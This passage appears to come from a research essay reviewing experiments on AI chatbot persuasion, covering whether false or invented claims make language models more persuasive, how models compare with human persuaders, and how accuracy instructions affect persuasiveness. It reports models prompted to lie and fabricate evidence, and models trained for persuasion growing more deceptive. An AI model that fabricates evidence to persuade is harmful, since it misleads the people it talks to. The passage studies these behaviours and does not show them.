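The deception prompt also left out the information prompt's instructions to cite specific studies, offer unfamiliar facts and answer common misconceptions. If this led the deceptive model to make two fewer claims per conversation, its persuasive effect would have fallen by about 0.6 points, enough to hide a benefit from lying.

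The comparison group may have had another advantage. Judging by the published sample sizes, it included about 400 conversations in which the reward model picked the replies. Selecting replies this way made this Llama model about 2 points more persuasive. Unless the researchers adjusted for that, it would have raised the group's average by about half a point, which could explain much of the 0.73-point difference.

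The test is better evidence about whether telling a model to lie makes it more persuasive than about whether false claims themselves persuade. More than 70% of the claims were still accurate under the deception prompt. Either the model lied much less than it was allowed to, or it was already making up nearly as much under the information prompt. In both cases, asking for fabrication produced no measurable gain in persuasion over the information prompt.

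### Holding the number of claims constant

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for a link between inaccurate claims and opinion change across all their randomized conditions. For each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, they calculated the average change in opinion, then used a regression to predict it from the average numbers of claims and inaccurate claims.

If the total number of claims stays the same, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so the coefficient on inaccurate claims estimates *f* − *t*. The coefficient on total claims estimates *t*, so the sum of the two coefficients estimates *f*. All figures in the table are in points of persuasion.

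| Conversations | True claim (*t*) | False minus true (*f* − *t*), with 95% interval | False claim (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 13 models | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| First experiment, GPT-4o only | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) | 0.23 |
| Second experiment | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) | 0.14 |
| Third experiment | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report no significant positive coefficient on inaccurate claims. This understates the result, because all four estimates are negative and two are far enough from zero that they are unlikely to be due to chance. At face value, false claims in the third experiment had almost no persuasive effect.

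But these are poor estimates of a false claim's effect. The first row implies that each false claim reduced persuasion by more than two points, which is hard to believe. Differences between models are a better explanation. In the first experiment, the smallest Qwen model got 40% of its claims right and moved opinion by 1.2 points, while GPT-4o got 85% right and moved it by 8.4. A weak model gets facts wrong and also argues badly, and the regression cannot separate the effect of false claims from the effect of poor arguments.

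Grok-3 creates a similar problem in the third experiment, because it made the most false claims and may have been less persuasive than GPT-4.5 for unrelated reasons. The GPT-4o row avoids this because it covers a single model, but its interval is too wide to be useful.

In the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that false claims don't persuade.

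### Evidence that deception helps

The idea that lying makes models more persuasive has some older support. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic compared written arguments by three generations of the company's Claude models. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that the most persuasive strategy in that study used "fabricated facts, stats and/or 'credible' sources".

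That strategy required the model to use statistics and sources, and allowed it to invent them. A model told to use as many real ones might have been as persuasive. Durmus and colleagues also chose issues that people were unlikely to have firm views on, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. Few readers would have known enough to recognize an invented fact.

Timm and colleagues ran an experiment with 33 people and GPT-4o mini. In some debates, they told the model to use realistic-looking statistics with sources, and to invent them if it had no genuine ones. This instruction allowed the model to add false claims when it had no true ones left, rather than to replace good evidence with them.

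The most successful version combined these statistics with arguments tailored to the participant's background and personality. It had a 51% chance of moving someone in the intended direction, compared with 32% for a written argument by a person. Among 33 people, that is a difference of about six. The debates were also interactive, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of false statistics.

### False and misleading statements in 3,563 conversations

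*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of conversations. Participants answered reasoning questions with correct answers, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed some of the questions with an adviser who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or, in some conversations, another participant. The researchers explicitly allowed the models to give false information.

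Another model, GPT-5.5, then tagged each of the 3,563 conversations for 14 features, including false statements and misleading statements, which were technically true but pointed towards the wrong answer. The researchers tested which features correlated with success when an AI adviser disagreed with the participant. They adjusted for the participant's initial confidence, the experiment and whether the adviser was arguing for the correct answer.

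The odds that the adviser succeeded were 1.51 times as high in conversations with misleading statements, so a 70% success rate without them would correspond to about 78% with them. The odds ratio was 1.58 when the researchers analyzed several features together. False statements had no detectable association with success.

The result for false statements is less informative than it looks. The models made false statements in 94% of conversations where they argued for a wrong answer and in 7% where they argued for a correct one, so adjusting for the correctness of the answer left few conversations that could reveal an effect of false statements. The tag also records only whether a conversation contained any false statements, not how many.

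The association with misleading statements may not be causal either. Human raters often disagreed about which conversations contained them, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 51 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. When the researchers tagged only the adviser's opening message, misleading statements no longer predicted success. This could be because advisers started making misleading statements in response to something the participant said. Jones and colleagues caution that showing causation would require random assignment.

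### Arguing for a false conclusion

Jones and colleagues randomized whether the adviser argued for the correct answer. To keep an adviser's track record from affecting the comparison, they looked at first conversations and at final conversations where the correctness of the answer was independent of that record. When the models disagreed with participants, they persuaded 81% of them when arguing for a correct answer and 71% when arguing for a wrong one.

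The gap was about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of it came from people who were confident in a correct answer and hard to dissuade. Arguing for a false conclusion therefore made persuasion harder when listeners knew the right answer and made little difference otherwise.

This doesn't measure the effect of individual false claims, because a persuader can also use them to support a true conclusion. When arguing for correct answers, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, including one that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Comparing correct answers argued with and without false statements would come closer to measuring that effect, though the advisers chose when to make them.

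False arguments also reduce a persuader's influence less when listeners never learn the truth. In the final conversation of the third experiment, the adviser argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about. When participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, advisers who had always been right persuaded 67% of them, compared with 21% for advisers who had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who discuss tax policy with a chatbot rarely get such quick and clear feedback.

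### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these experiments randomized the truth of individual claims while keeping their number, specificity and style the same. Researchers could do this by giving a model a prepared list of claims for each issue, with a true and a false version of each. If a real study found that a policy cut hospital waiting times by 12%, the false version might say 14%, with the same kind of source and amount of detail. The system would randomly choose which version of each claim the model had to use. Comparing how much the two versions persuade would estimate *f* − *t*, and randomly leaving out some claims would estimate how much including a claim adds to persuasion.

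Such an experiment would not need more participants than earlier ones had. In a conversation with ten claims, making five of them false would increase persuasion by 1.5 points if a false claim is twice as persuasive as a true one. The British fabrication test had about 3,600 participants, enough to detect a difference of that size more than 80% of the time. With about 13,000 participants, researchers could detect the difference if a false claim were one and a half times as persuasive as a true one, and the third British experiment had nearly 20,000.

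Matching the claims so closely means the experiment could find no difference even if lying is very useful in practice. Few listeners would know whether the real figure was 12% or 14%, and they would have little reason to react differently to the two, but a real liar would exaggerate more. Researchers would need another condition in which the model could make the false version as strong as possible while keeping it plausible, perhaps by claiming a 40% cut and crediting a famous hospital.

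If invented claims were more persuasive than true ones only when they were stronger than the real evidence, lying would help because it isn't limited by that evidence. Requiring accuracy would then reduce persuasiveness most where the real evidence is weakest, and giving a model more true claims would fully make up for the loss only if some were as strong as the invented ones.

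## How accurate and how persuasive human political communication is

In the most persuasive British conversations, 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate. How bad that is depends partly on how accurate people are when they argue for the same positions. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin recommends asking "Compared to what?" about any effect of chatbots. For political persuasion, the comparison is with the politicians, advertisements and canvassers whose messages a chatbot might replace. If people also become less accurate as they become more persuasive, the tradeoff isn't unique to language models.

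### Why fact-checkers' files don't give an error rate

Fact-checking sites have rated thousands of statements by politicians, but these ratings can't be used to estimate how often politicians make false statements, because fact-checkers mostly pick statements they already doubt. Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota site, quoted PolitiFact's explanation that it checks a statement when its staff think the speaker is wrong. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, adds that PolitiFact checks people more often if they make a series of inaccurate statements. This is a sensible way to choose statements if the goal is to correct falsehoods.

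Suppose a politician makes 100 checkable claims, 10 of them false. If fact-checkers examine half of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, about 74% of their verdicts will be "false", even though 90% of the politician's claims were true. In general, the odds that a checked claim is false are the odds for all the politician's claims multiplied by how many times as likely fact-checkers are to check a false claim as a true one. If 75% of the verdicts are "false", the politician could be wrong 10% of the time, with false claims 27 times as likely to be checked as true ones, or wrong half the time, with false claims three times as likely to be checked.

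Comparisons between politicians have the same problem, because fact-checkers may choose statements to check by stricter criteria for one side than for the other. In 2013, a research group reported that PolitiFact rated Republicans as less credible than Democrats. Washington Monthly's *Is Politifact Biased Against Republicans* (2013) objected that without random sampling, the ratings can't support firm conclusions about the parties' honesty or PolitiFact's bias.

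### Campaign advertisements

Advertisements are easier to study because researchers can list all of them. *Blind Spots* (Amazeen, 2012) compared the English-language television ads from the 2008 US general election with the ratings of two fact-checking sites. The sites had found at least one inaccuracy in just under 30% of the ads, but they had never evaluated another 70%, so nearly every ad they evaluated contained one. The true share of ads with an inaccuracy could be anywhere from just under 30% to almost 100%.

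Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. In June 2012, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that politically active outside nonprofits had spent 85% of their presidential TV ad money on ads with at least one deceptive claim. The share was 57% for other large groups and super PACs, which can raise unlimited money but must disclose their donors. In the center's next report, *APPC Calculates Dollars Spent by Third Party Groups on Deceptive TV Ads*, the shares were 27% for the nonprofits and 29% for super PACs. The center noted that the groups might have become more accurate or that fact-checkers might have checked fewer ads. *Deception in Third Party Advertising in the 2012 Presidential Campaign* found that the top groups spent more than a fifth of their money over the whole campaign on ads with a misleading claim.

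These figures also use a different unit from the AI studies. An ad counts as inaccurate if any claim in it is wrong, whereas the British figures are shares of claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade, shows how much the unit matters. Of the chatbot's 12,681 claims, 95.7% scored above 50 for accuracy, but 25% of its 1,448 conversations contained at least one claim that scored 50 or below, close to the figure for the 2008 ads.

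The share of claims counted as inaccurate also depends on the cutoff. Amazeen found some degree of inaccuracy in more than three-quarters of the claims that fact-checkers had evaluated, but counting any inaccuracy is a stricter test than requiring a score above 50. With a cutoff of 50, 4% of the chatbot's claims would count as inaccurate, and with a cutoff of 90, about 30% would. The files on politicians and ads therefore can't show whether a model that gets 30% of its claims wrong is worse than an ordinary campaign.

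### How much human messages persuade

The persuasive effects of human messages are much better known, because campaigns and academics have run large randomized experiments. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments from 2016 that tested 49 presidential campaign ads on 34,000 people. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.056 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice could be due to chance. Both figures appear in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which left the paper's conclusions unchanged.

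Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed a larger archive of 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The archive includes every ad the campaigns tested on one company's platform, so the analysis doesn't leave out unsuccessful ads. The researchers expect much smaller effects outside a survey, where people see ads among many other things and vote days or weeks later.

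The table lists those ads alongside the text conversations from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders.

| Persuader | What the researchers measured | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ads, 2020 US presidential race | Vote choice | 0.8 |
| Ads, other US races in 2020 | Vote choice | 1.2 |
| Ads, US races in 2018 | Vote choice | 2.3 |
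| Randomly recruited laypeople | Opinion on a policy | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Opinion on a policy | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Opinion on a policy | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Opinion on a policy | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Opinion on a policy | 9.7 |
| AI models | Opinion on a policy | about 13.9 |

The table exaggerates the advantage of AI over ads. The ads were short messages about candidates, while the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and were about policies, on which people are easier to persuade. When Lin and colleagues had models argue for Harris or Trump, the share of participants who said they would vote for the model's candidate rose by only one to two points. That is slightly more than the 0.8 points for a presidential ad in 2020, but the conversation took much longer.

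The comparison with human persuaders is fairer because they had the same task, issues and listeners as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each of 275 people's effects separately, and the highest was 9.9 points. The gap extended to behavior. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 17.2 pence, compared with 6.4 pence for canvassers who worked for a fundraising firm. In a follow-up survey months later, the effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

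Earlier studies had found little difference in persuasiveness between people and models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Seven of the 12 used single written messages, most of them by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Those models were weaker, and single messages left little room for the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, which is that a model can write far more than a person in the same conversation.

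One of the seven studies found a clear AI advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or people paid for success try to steer quiz takers towards a randomly assigned right or wrong answer. Without any influence, quiz takers would have given the assigned answer about half the time. They gave it 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% with Claude, so Claude's influence was about 1.8 times as large.

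### Whether inaccuracy helps human politicians

If false claims win a politician support, correcting them should reduce that support. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues tested this in *Processing political misinformation* (2017), using true and false statements from Donald Trump's campaign. After the researchers corrected the false ones, Trump's supporters believed them less but did not change how they planned to vote. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people fact-checks of claims from Trump's 2016 convention speech and from a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change opinions of him.

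These results suggest that a politician loses little support when caught making false claims, at least among people who already have a firm opinion of the politician. They don't establish that the false claims had won support in the first place. If a false statistic about crime had won Trump votes, retracting it should have lost him some, unless people kept their opinion after forgetting or discarding the reason for it. Supporters may have chosen Trump for other reasons. When a model argues about a policy that the listener has hardly considered, by contrast, its claims may be most of the information the listener has.

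The large ad experiments don't directly compare the persuasive effects of accurate and inaccurate ads. Hewitt and colleagues coded features such as each ad's messenger, tone, emotional appeals and use of evidence, but they don't list accuracy. Unlike in the AI experiments, using facts didn't reliably make ads more effective. Features that were associated with larger effects in 2018 weren't in 2020. Short ads have room for only a few facts, which may be too few to make an ad more persuasive.

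Amazeen found that, among ads that fact-checkers had evaluated, attack ads were significantly more likely than other kinds to contain inaccuracies, so they should work better if inaccuracy makes ads much more persuasive. In the 2016 experiments, attack ads changed candidates' ratings no more than promotional ads did. Their effect on vote choice was 2.8 points larger, but the standard error was 1.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. This is weak, indirect evidence, because attack ads differ from promotional ads in much more than accuracy and the two studies covered different elections.

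Campaigns may still believe that inaccuracy helps. In 2008, ads with at least one inaccuracy aired twice as often as ads that fact-checkers never evaluated, and candidates who were losing momentum were more likely to run inaccurate attack ads. But fact-checkers prefer to check claims that many people have heard, so they were probably most likely to check the ads that aired most. The difference in airtime may therefore reflect the fact-checkers' choices more than the campaigns'.

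### People and models under the same fact-check

The 2026 experiments avoid the selection problem because Hackenburg and colleagues extracted and checked claims from the human persuaders' messages in the same way as from the models'. Like a model trained only to change beliefs, the debaters were rewarded for persuasion but not for accuracy. For each conversation, they earned a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

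By that check, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. So a model can use many facts in an argument and still get a smaller share of them wrong than people do. The human figures are probably less precise, because a debater made only three to five checkable claims per conversation.

The AI made far more claims than the coached debaters, about 37 per conversation compared with about 4.6. Even if half of the debaters' claims had been inaccurate, an AI making 37 claims would have needed to be 94% accurate to make no more inaccurate claims than they did. At 90% accuracy, it would leave a listener with about four inaccurate claims and 33 accurate ones. Whether that listener is better informed than one who spoke to a debater depends on how much damage each false claim does, which accuracy rates don't measure.

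Part of this difference comes from typing. The website blocked copying and pasting, and persuaders could not write while they waited for an answer, so debaters produced about 34 words a minute. People speak several times faster than that, so a person could make many more claims in a spoken debate, though still fewer than a model can make in writing.

In a second comparison, Jones and colleagues studied conversations about reasoning questions and found at least one false statement in 51% of those with AI advisers and 49% of those with human advisers. The raw comparison favors the humans, because only models played an adviser who always argued for the wrong answer. After the researchers adjusted for the assigned answer and the experimental condition, human advisers were more likely than AI advisers to say something false. Many of the humans' false statements were probably honest mistakes. The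 advisers were not experts, and the questions were hard enough that students in a pretest got only 47% right when choosing between two options. The result is therefore better evidence of what ordinary people know than of how much professional campaigners distort the truth.

### Whether people face the same tradeoff

People also seem to persuade better when they make more claims. In the debater experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect among the human groups, about the same as among the AI groups. This casts doubt on a contrast that Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington drew in December 2025, when she told Science News that it was an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. In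 their main comparison, which left out the slowed-down AI, the estimated gap was 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 points in one direction to 1.1 in the other.

The result for humans comes from four groups, two of which are largely the same debaters before and after coaching. With only four data points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The more persuasive groups also had more skill, practice or preparation, any of which could have given them both better arguments and more facts.

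Coaching comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of claims, because the same people argued about the same issues twice. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, making 54% more claims should have made them about 1.6 points more persuasive. They actually gained 1.0 point, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5, which is consistent with both that prediction and no gain.

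People therefore probably have the same incentive to pile up claims as language models do, although models can act on it much more easily. It is less clear whether people become less accurate as they make more claims. A well-prepared debater who can make only five claims has little reason to include a doubtful one, but a model making its thirty-seventh may have already used its best evidence. The better models seem to be at least as accurate per claim as the people they out-argue, and the worst are clearly less accurate. Because all of them make many more claims than people do, even an accurate model will usually tell a listener more false things in one conversation than a person would.

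## Telling the model to be accurate

The debaters were paid for persuading people but not for being accurate. A chatbot's operator can ask for both by adding an accuracy instruction, a line in the prompt telling the model to use only true information while it persuades. This is the easiest remedy for inaccurate persuasion, because it needs no new training and no access to outside sources. The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues give the fullest evidence on how well the instruction works and how much it reduces persuasion.

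### What the instruction replaced

In the first three of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a theory that each participant had named. The first used a version of the model without its safeguards. The second used the standard model with 814 participants, and the third added the accuracy instruction, with 818 participants.

The instruction required the model to provide strong, specific evidence and use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence". Its arguments had to be accurate and truthful even if the conspiracy it was arguing for never happened. The last sentence gave the model two goals to optimize for, accuracy and successful persuasion.

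The second experiment's prompt explicitly permitted the model to lie and invent evidence, so it is not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of forbidding lies. A model given no guidance on honesty would probably fall somewhere between the two, so adding the instruction to an ordinary persuasion prompt might change less than these results suggest.

| GPT-4o argued | Prompt | Belief moved towards its side (points) | Average claim rating (0–100) |
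|---|---|---|---|
| For the theory | Lying permitted | 11.9 | 77 |
| For the theory | Accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 90 |
| Against the theory | Lying permitted | 12.9 | 89 |
| Against the theory | Accurate arguments only | 11.0 | 91 |

The model was about equally persuasive for and against the theories when it was free to lie, but more than twice as persuasive against them as for them when it was told to be accurate. These effects come from the July 2026 version of the paper. The claim ratings come from the January version, which put the two effects under the accuracy instruction at 4.8 and 11.2 points.

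The two experiments took place at different times with different participants, who each chose their own theory. If the participants in the third experiment were simply harder to persuade, the effect would have fallen in both directions. It fell by 7.3 points when the model argued for a theory and by 1.9 points when it argued against one. Even if differences between the groups caused the whole 1.9-point fall, the instruction would still have reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about 5.4 points.

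### Refusing to argue and arguing less well

The instruction weakened the case for the theories, partly because the model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model was supposed to argue against a theory, it did so in 99.5% of cases.

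Even when the model did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was only 64% of what it was when the model was allowed to lie. The averages imply a gain of about 7.9 points in these conversations, which made up 85.2% of the total, since the other 14.8% averaged −14.4 points and the overall average was 4.6.

Weaker arguments and refusals each explain about half of the loss. If the model had argued for every theory as well as it did when it complied, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.9 points, a loss of 4.0. The conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory account for the other 3.3. Doing the calculation in the opposite order attributes 3.4 points to weaker arguments and 3.9 to refusals. In their discussion, Costello and colleagues say the loss was "largely" due to the model not complying, which understates how much weaker its honest arguments were.

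Refusals reveal little about how persuasive accurate arguments can be, and an operator might avoid them with another prompt or a more compliant model. The weaker arguments are a better measure of how much persuasive effect is lost by being accurate. For this model and these theories, they reduced the effect by about a third. This estimate comes from one prompt, and a better honest persuader might lose less.

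The theories that the model refused to promote might also have the weakest honest case, which would make the remaining theories look easier to defend than they were. To check, the researchers generated the replies the model would have given the same participants under the other prompts. They then compared arguments for and against a theory only where the model would have been willing to argue for it. Arguments for the theories were still less persuasive, by 3.1 points (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1).

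That gap is small given that most of the theories were false. An honest case for them was still roughly 70% as persuasive as an honest case against them. The researchers also counted a conversation as arguing for a theory based on the model's first reply alone, so the model may have moved away from that position later in some conversations.

### Whether accuracy costs less when the conclusion is true

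The results in the table fit the obvious interpretation, which is that accuracy makes a model slightly less persuasive when the evidence supports its conclusion and much less persuasive when it doesn't. But they don't test this interpretation as well as they seem to.

The model's claims against the theories already had an average accuracy rating of 89 when it was allowed to lie. Telling it to be accurate raised that rating by only two points, compared with 13 points for claims in favor of the theories. Because the instruction changed the claims against the theories so little, it couldn't have made them much less persuasive. To learn how much persuasiveness a model loses when it has to argue accurately for a true conclusion, researchers would have to start with one that argues for it inaccurately, such as a model that makes up studies to support vaccination, and then make it stop.

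For each point of accuracy gained, the model may have lost at least as much persuasion when arguing against the theories as when arguing for them. Arguing for them, it lost 7.3 points of persuasion and gained 13 points of accuracy, a loss of about 0.6 per point gained. Arguing against them, it lost 1.9 and gained two, a loss of about 1.0 per point. The second ratio is very unreliable, because the 1.9-point loss could be chance and the two-point gain is a small difference between rounded averages. But these data give no reason to think that removing a false claim reduced persuasion less for the side with the better evidence.

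The size of the loss when the model argues against the theories is also uncertain. Costello and colleagues call the effects of these arguments statistically equivalent across their experiments, meaning that they found no significant difference. With about 400 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is probably around three points, judging by the interval for the 3.1-point gap. A true loss of four or five points would be compatible with their result.

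The experiments do show that the model had much less need to lie when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for one. It was allowed to invent evidence in both cases, yet its claims were far more accurate when it argued against the theory. This is one reason to expect that the persuasiveness lost by requiring accuracy depends on the conclusion, since a model with good evidence for its side has fewer claims to drop.

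Evidence on topics other than conspiracy theories is mixed. Jones and colleagues also let their models lie, and found a 10-point advantage for arguing for the correct answer in 677 conversations. Their preregistered analyses, which used only participants' final conversations, gave limited support for any advantage. Most of the support came from an exploratory analysis of first conversations. Each analysis may have had too small a sample to detect a moderate difference.

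Some models in that study conceded the argument partway through, much as GPT-4o sometimes abandoned a conspiracy theory. Excluding those conversations removes many of the participants who argued best, and false arguments might well have failed with them even if the models had been unable to concede. Jones and colleagues therefore treat the resulting estimates as lower bounds on the advantage of arguing for the truth.

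The two studies suggest that a persuader who is free to lie gains at most a modest advantage from arguing for a true conclusion. The advantage was large only when Costello and colleagues also required the model to argue accurately.

### What happens after the conversation

All these effects come from ratings taken right after the conversation, which favors a persuader who lies. Costello and colleagues also measured belief after a correction. Participants who had talked with a model promoting a theory then had a second chat, in which a model that had read the first conversation rebutted its incorrect points. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also followed up conversations that had argued against a theory, and the effect of those conversations persisted.

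A persuader that lies to support a false conclusion may therefore gain 12 points and then lose all of them when the listener hears a good rebuttal. Requiring accuracy would then make it no less persuasive in the end. But the correction was immediate, thorough and specific to what the listener had just heard. Few people get such a correction after talking to a chatbot, and someone who never hears a rebuttal may keep the false belief for a long time.

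Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations promoting a theory had much smaller effects. The largest increases in willingness to post in support of it were 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and either could be due to chance.

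These models were allowed to lie, and Claude and Grok each raised private belief by more than 20 points. If a campaign wants people to spread its message as well as believe it, lying for a false conclusion seems to help much less than you would expect from the belief ratings. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people may be more careful about sharing in a study than they are in practice.

### Political issues

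Fact-checkers can't rate most political positions as true or false, and the conspiracy experiments don't cover them. The results suggest that the loss of persuasion ranges from almost none where the honest case is strong to about a third where it is very weak, and most policy positions probably fall in between.

The prompts that Lin and colleagues published for the election experiments told the model that its approach should be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", but did not tell it to avoid false statements or invented evidence. The British information prompt didn't either. A model can comply with such prompts by filling its messages with statistics, whether or not the statistics are right. The published election prompts therefore don't quite support Vargiu and Nai's commentary, which says that models in those experiments spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions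 to remain truthful".

The Polish experiment gives a rough idea of how much the phrase "fact-based" affected accuracy. Lin and colleagues randomly gave some models a shorter prompt that left out the phrase and much of the other advice on how to persuade, but kept some advice on style. These models' average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with the full prompt (95% interval 0.1 to 2.0), from a base of about 79. Asking the models to be fact-based therefore made almost no difference, unless some of the other omitted advice had reduced accuracy and masked the benefit.

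Models can also be accurate without being asked. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics, the persuasion prompts didn't mention facts or accuracy, yet the median accuracy score was 90. Only the control group's model, which argued that cats are better than dogs, was told not to make false statements.

The closest policy study with a real honesty instruction is *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In it, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had three messages to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists. The researchers instructed it to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasiveness, but not to fabricate evidence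 or persuade through deception.

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of those who had strongly agreed with it, 34% gave up the view entirely. Agreement fell by 0.86 points even among people who had just read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A model told to be honest can evidently change people's minds on economic policy.

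DiGiuseppe and Robison were studying the warnings and gave the instruction to every group, so we don't know how much more persuasive the model would have been without it. Their article also doesn't report how accurate the model's claims were. Some of the fall in agreement would have happened without any persuasion, because the researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception, and people selected for a high rating tend to give a lower one the next time. The model always argued for the expert consensus, where the honest case should be strongest. A harder test would be to have it argue honestly against that consensus, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves.

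A direct test would randomly add the accuracy instruction to the British information prompt and have the model argue both sides of each issue. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o would be a good candidate because only 62% of its claims were accurate under that prompt, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Judging by the precision of the British fabrication test, detecting a one-point loss of persuasion would take about 7,300 participants. Detecting a loss that is one point larger for poorly supported positions than for well-supported ones would take about four times as many, roughly as many as the first British experiment had.

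### Falsehoods the model can recognize

An accuracy instruction works by changing which claims a model makes. It gives the model no new information, so it helps only if the model can already identify, at least roughly, which of its claims are doubtful.

GPT-4o apparently could do this for conspiracy theories. The average accuracy rating of its claims in favor of them rose from 77 to 90, about the same as for its claims against them. It may have identified individual falsehoods and left them out, or it may have moved to safer material in general, such as documented cases of government secrecy. Either way, it could have avoided much of its earlier inaccuracy without new information, which isn't surprising because its earlier prompt had invited it to lie.

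Conspiracy theories are also an easy subject for a model to be accurate about. Participants often chose famous ones, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or the September 11 attacks, and people have written at length about both the claims and the rebuttals. A model trained on this writing will often identify a claim as disputed, but it is less likely to detect that it has misstated a figure from a report on water infrastructure.

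A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share *a* of a model's claims are accurate, and the instruction makes it drop every false claim that it recognizes, which is a share *d* of them. If it keeps all its true claims, its new accuracy is:

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

The March version of GPT-4o was 62% accurate under the information prompt. If it recognized and left out half of its false claims, its accuracy would rise to 77%. To reach 90%, it would have to recognize and leave out 82% of them.

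A cautious model would also drop some true claims it wasn't sure about. If GPT-4o dropped half of its false claims and a fifth of its true ones, it would make about 19 claims instead of 28, and 72% of them would be accurate. Based on the earlier estimates of persuasion per claim, it would lose between 1.4 and 2.6 points of persuasion. A model that is poor at judging its own claims loses more persuasion for a smaller gain in accuracy.

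It is unclear how many of their own errors persuasive models recognize. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the model prosecutors sometimes lied knowingly and sometimes failed to recognize their own fabrications. Unrecognized errors may be common, because Llama became only slightly less accurate when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make up evidence. The more natural reading of this result is that most of Llama's errors under the ordinary information prompt were honest mistakes, which an accuracy instruction would not have corrected. The drop would also have been small if most of those errors were already deliberate, but nothing in the ordinary prompt encouraged Llama to lie.

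Other instructions in the same prompt can also conflict with the instruction to be accurate. A model told to cite specific studies that the listener has never heard of, and to use only true information, can do both only while it can correctly recall enough obscure studies. After that, it has to make fewer claims or less certain ones. Costello and colleagues also prompted their model to give strong, specific evidence, and its claims were still accurate. But their prompt also required the model to always use accurate arguments, which left little doubt about which instruction took priority. An operator who adds "be accurate" to the end of a long list of demands for more evidence may get less accurate claims.

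Further training can also weaken an instruction. The models that El and Zou trained to win over audiences became more deceptive in most tasks, even though their prompts told them to stay faithful to the source. An operator who wants to spread a falsehood can leave the instruction out, but the developer can train the model to behave as if it were there. GPT-5.2 mostly behaved this way when told to promote conspiracy theories. For an honest operator, the main limit is the model's knowledge, because a model that follows the instruction will still repeat a wrong figure if it learned that figure as fact.

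## Grounding claims in retrieved sources

Unlike an instruction to be accurate, retrieval grounding can correct errors in what the model has learned, because it gives the model documents to work from. The operator can supply the documents in advance or let the model search for them, and can add a check on each claim before the listener sees it.

### From a point to a checked claim

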